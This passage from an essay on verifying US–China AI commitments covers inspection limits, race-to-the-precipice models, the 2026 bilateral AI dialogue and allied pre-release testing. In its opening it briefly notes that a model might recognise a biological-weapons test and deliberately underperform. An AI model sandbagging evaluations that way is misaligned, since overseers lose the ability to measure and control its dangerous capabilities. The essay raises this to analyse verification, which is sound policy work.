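If the United States and China agreed to test every powerful model for its ability to help make biological weapons before releasing it, computing records could show whether and when each test ran, and on which model. But the records could not show whether the questions were hard enough, or whether the model recognised the test and deliberately underperformed.

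The two states could agree on the questions in advance, but a developer could then train its model to do badly on them. If each side instead wrote secret questions for the other's models, it would have to reveal some of what it knew about making weapons. A shared test would be easier to arrange for less dangerous subjects.

Decisions would be harder to check than tests. A log might show that an official received a worrying test result before a release, but not whether the official read it or what a minister said about it by phone. Military decisions would be harder still to check, because using a model takes far less computing power than training it, and an army can do it at a base closed to foreign inspectors. If a state claims that an officer approves every strike, a log may show that somebody pressed a button each time, but not whether that person had four seconds or an hour to consider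 the target.

Interviews could fill some of these gaps if staff felt able to talk. An engineer who told a rival's inspectors about a secret project could face prosecution for espionage. An agreement might include immunity, but the engineer would have to trust the government they had just accused to honor it. A state would probably also insist on at least as much control over interviews as OpenAI has over Apollo's. Defectors could still tell inspectors where to look, as Pasechnik did.

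These checks are therefore much better suited to verifying a limit on the size of training runs than a promise of careful testing or human control. Even with a size limit, inspectors would face the old problem of proving that no hidden sites exist.

### Whether knowing a rival's strength makes anyone safer

In Fearon's theory of war, rivals that know each other's strength can more easily settle without fighting, but in a race to build a dangerous technology, the same knowledge could encourage them to take more risks.

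Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2016) model such a race in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each team has a level of capability and chooses how much care to take, from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its care. The team with the highest score wins and builds the AI, which works safely with a probability equal to the winner's care. If the AI doesn't work safely, everyone suffers a disaster.

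Suppose two teams are each equally likely to have any capability from 0 to 2, and each thinks losing to its rival would be as bad as a disaster. If neither team knows even its own capability, both take full care, because the extra chance of winning from cutting corners doesn't outweigh the extra danger. If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses care equal to half that capability. If both teams know both capabilities, the weaker team takes no care at all, since that is its only chance of winning. The stronger team can then take care equal to its lead, up to a maximum of 1.

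| What the teams know | Risk of disaster with capabilities 1.2 and 0.9 | Risk with capabilities 1.8 and 0.5 | Average risk over all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 40% | 10% | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 70% | 0% | 42% |

A government usually has some idea of its own strength, so the last two rows are the more useful comparison for verification. Learning about the rival makes a close race much more dangerous and a lopsided one safer, and in this example it increases the danger on average.

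Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager study the same three states of knowledge in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, any lead in score guarantees victory. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager vary how decisive a lead is, so the team that performs worse may still win. They find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. Revealing capabilities discourages risk-taking when the teams are far apart and encourages it when they are close, so it can raise or lower the overall danger.

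A simplified race shows how much the rule for winning matters. In this race, each lead of 0.1 in score adds only ten percentage points to an even chance of winning, and the teams' capabilities never differ by more than 0.5. If neither team knows its own or its rival's capability, both choose a care level of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50%. If both know that one leads by 0.3 in capability, the stronger team chooses 0.6 and the weaker 0.4. The stronger team then wins 60% of the time, and the risk falls slightly to 48%. The weaker team still takes some care because it can have a fair chance of winning without giving up care entirely.

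Which model fits the United States and China depends partly on how close their AI capabilities are. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks America is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. If he is right, proof of exactly how small the gap is could make both sides less careful. The answer also depends on whether a small lead in AI would bring lasting dominance, which nobody knows. In both models, capability is fixed, but an inspection might help the weaker side catch up by showing it how the stronger side succeeded.

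Evidence about a rival's care, by contrast, can support an agreement to be careful. In the first model, both teams know that their capabilities are 1.2 and 0.9. Each team might also value a safe victory by its rival half as much as its own. In the equilibrium that Armstrong and his co-authors describe, the stronger team then chooses a care level of 0.6 and wins, which is worth 0.6 to it and 0.3 to the weaker team. If both agreed to take full care, those values would rise to 1 and 0.5.

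The weaker team could still cheat by secretly cutting its care to just under 0.7. It would then win the race, which would be worth almost 0.7 to it. If getting caught meant a return to the race, where it can expect 0.3, cheating would no longer benefit the team once the chance of getting caught reached about one half. An inspection would therefore need c·d·r of at least 0.5. The example is invented, but it shows why two rivals might benefit from inspecting each other's safety practices even if they would be wise to keep their latest results secret.

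### The American and Chinese dialogue

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI risks but have not agreed to any inspections. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first dialogue took place in September as part of trade talks in the United States. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit between Presidents Trump and Xi later that month ended without a formal AI agreement.

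It did produce two promises. The White House announced a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), which gives China's account, describes the same two arrangements.

Talks can reveal something about a rival's AI even without inspections. According to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, former American officials argued in July that AI safety talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can also read this argument, which gives them a reason to say less in such talks.

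The incident channel would show each government only what the other chose to report. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need to make their big AI companies report serious incidents at home, then agree on which ones to pass on. He suggested that one trigger might be an AI agent breaking into websites or other online systems in either country. Without a federal reporting law, the US government could learn of an incident after California does.

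A warning through the channel might stop a crisis if the other side believed it. Suppose an American company's agents shut down a Chinese hospital during a test that went wrong. Washington could say at once that it was an accident, but it would say the same about a deliberate attack, so Beijing would have little reason to believe the message alone. To support it, the company might have to show Chinese investigators the agents' records, as OpenAI did for METR and Redwood after the Hugging Face attack. Those investigators struggled to get a reasonably complete set even though they weren't working for a rival power. The two governments would benefit from agreeing in advance on what records to share.

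The dialogue may also cover safety practices. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A government can explain its testing methods without revealing how capable its models are, so the race models give little reason to fear such an exchange. But the exchange would not show whether a rival actually tests its models the way it says they should be tested. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri suggests that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. A shared list of duties would at least give each side a specific claim to check.

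Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement. The Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), reports Xi saying more generally that AI should always remain under human control. According to TechRadar, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

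The understanding limits what states do, as Vaynman and Volpe recommend for technologies in the dead zone, but it lacks the advantage they had in mind, which is that other states can see violations. A state that sees a missile hit one of its ships may be unable to tell whether a person or a machine chose the target.

UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported in November that the Chinese and US governments had set their next AI dialogue for the 27th. Even in a productive meeting, each side would hear only what the other's officials chose to say, unless they also agreed on a way to check it.

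### What an ally can see

One government has already examined another country's most advanced models, but the two countries are allies. In November 2024, Britain's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and its American counterpart published the results of joint tests of a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Before its release, they had tested its abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and how well its safeguards worked.

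Such tests give British officials direct evidence of what an American model can do, sometimes before the public can use it. They reveal much less about how the company decides whether to release a model, and nothing about what the American armed forces do with AI in secret. Like METR and Apollo, Britain also depends on the developers' cooperation for early access.

A favourable British report would do little to reassure China, which could reasonably suspect Britain of protecting the United States, its ally. Inspectors from a wider group of countries, including some that China trusts, might be more convincing. But American developers would then have to show their unreleased models to more governments, and China would presumably have to accept the same inspectors in its own laboratories.
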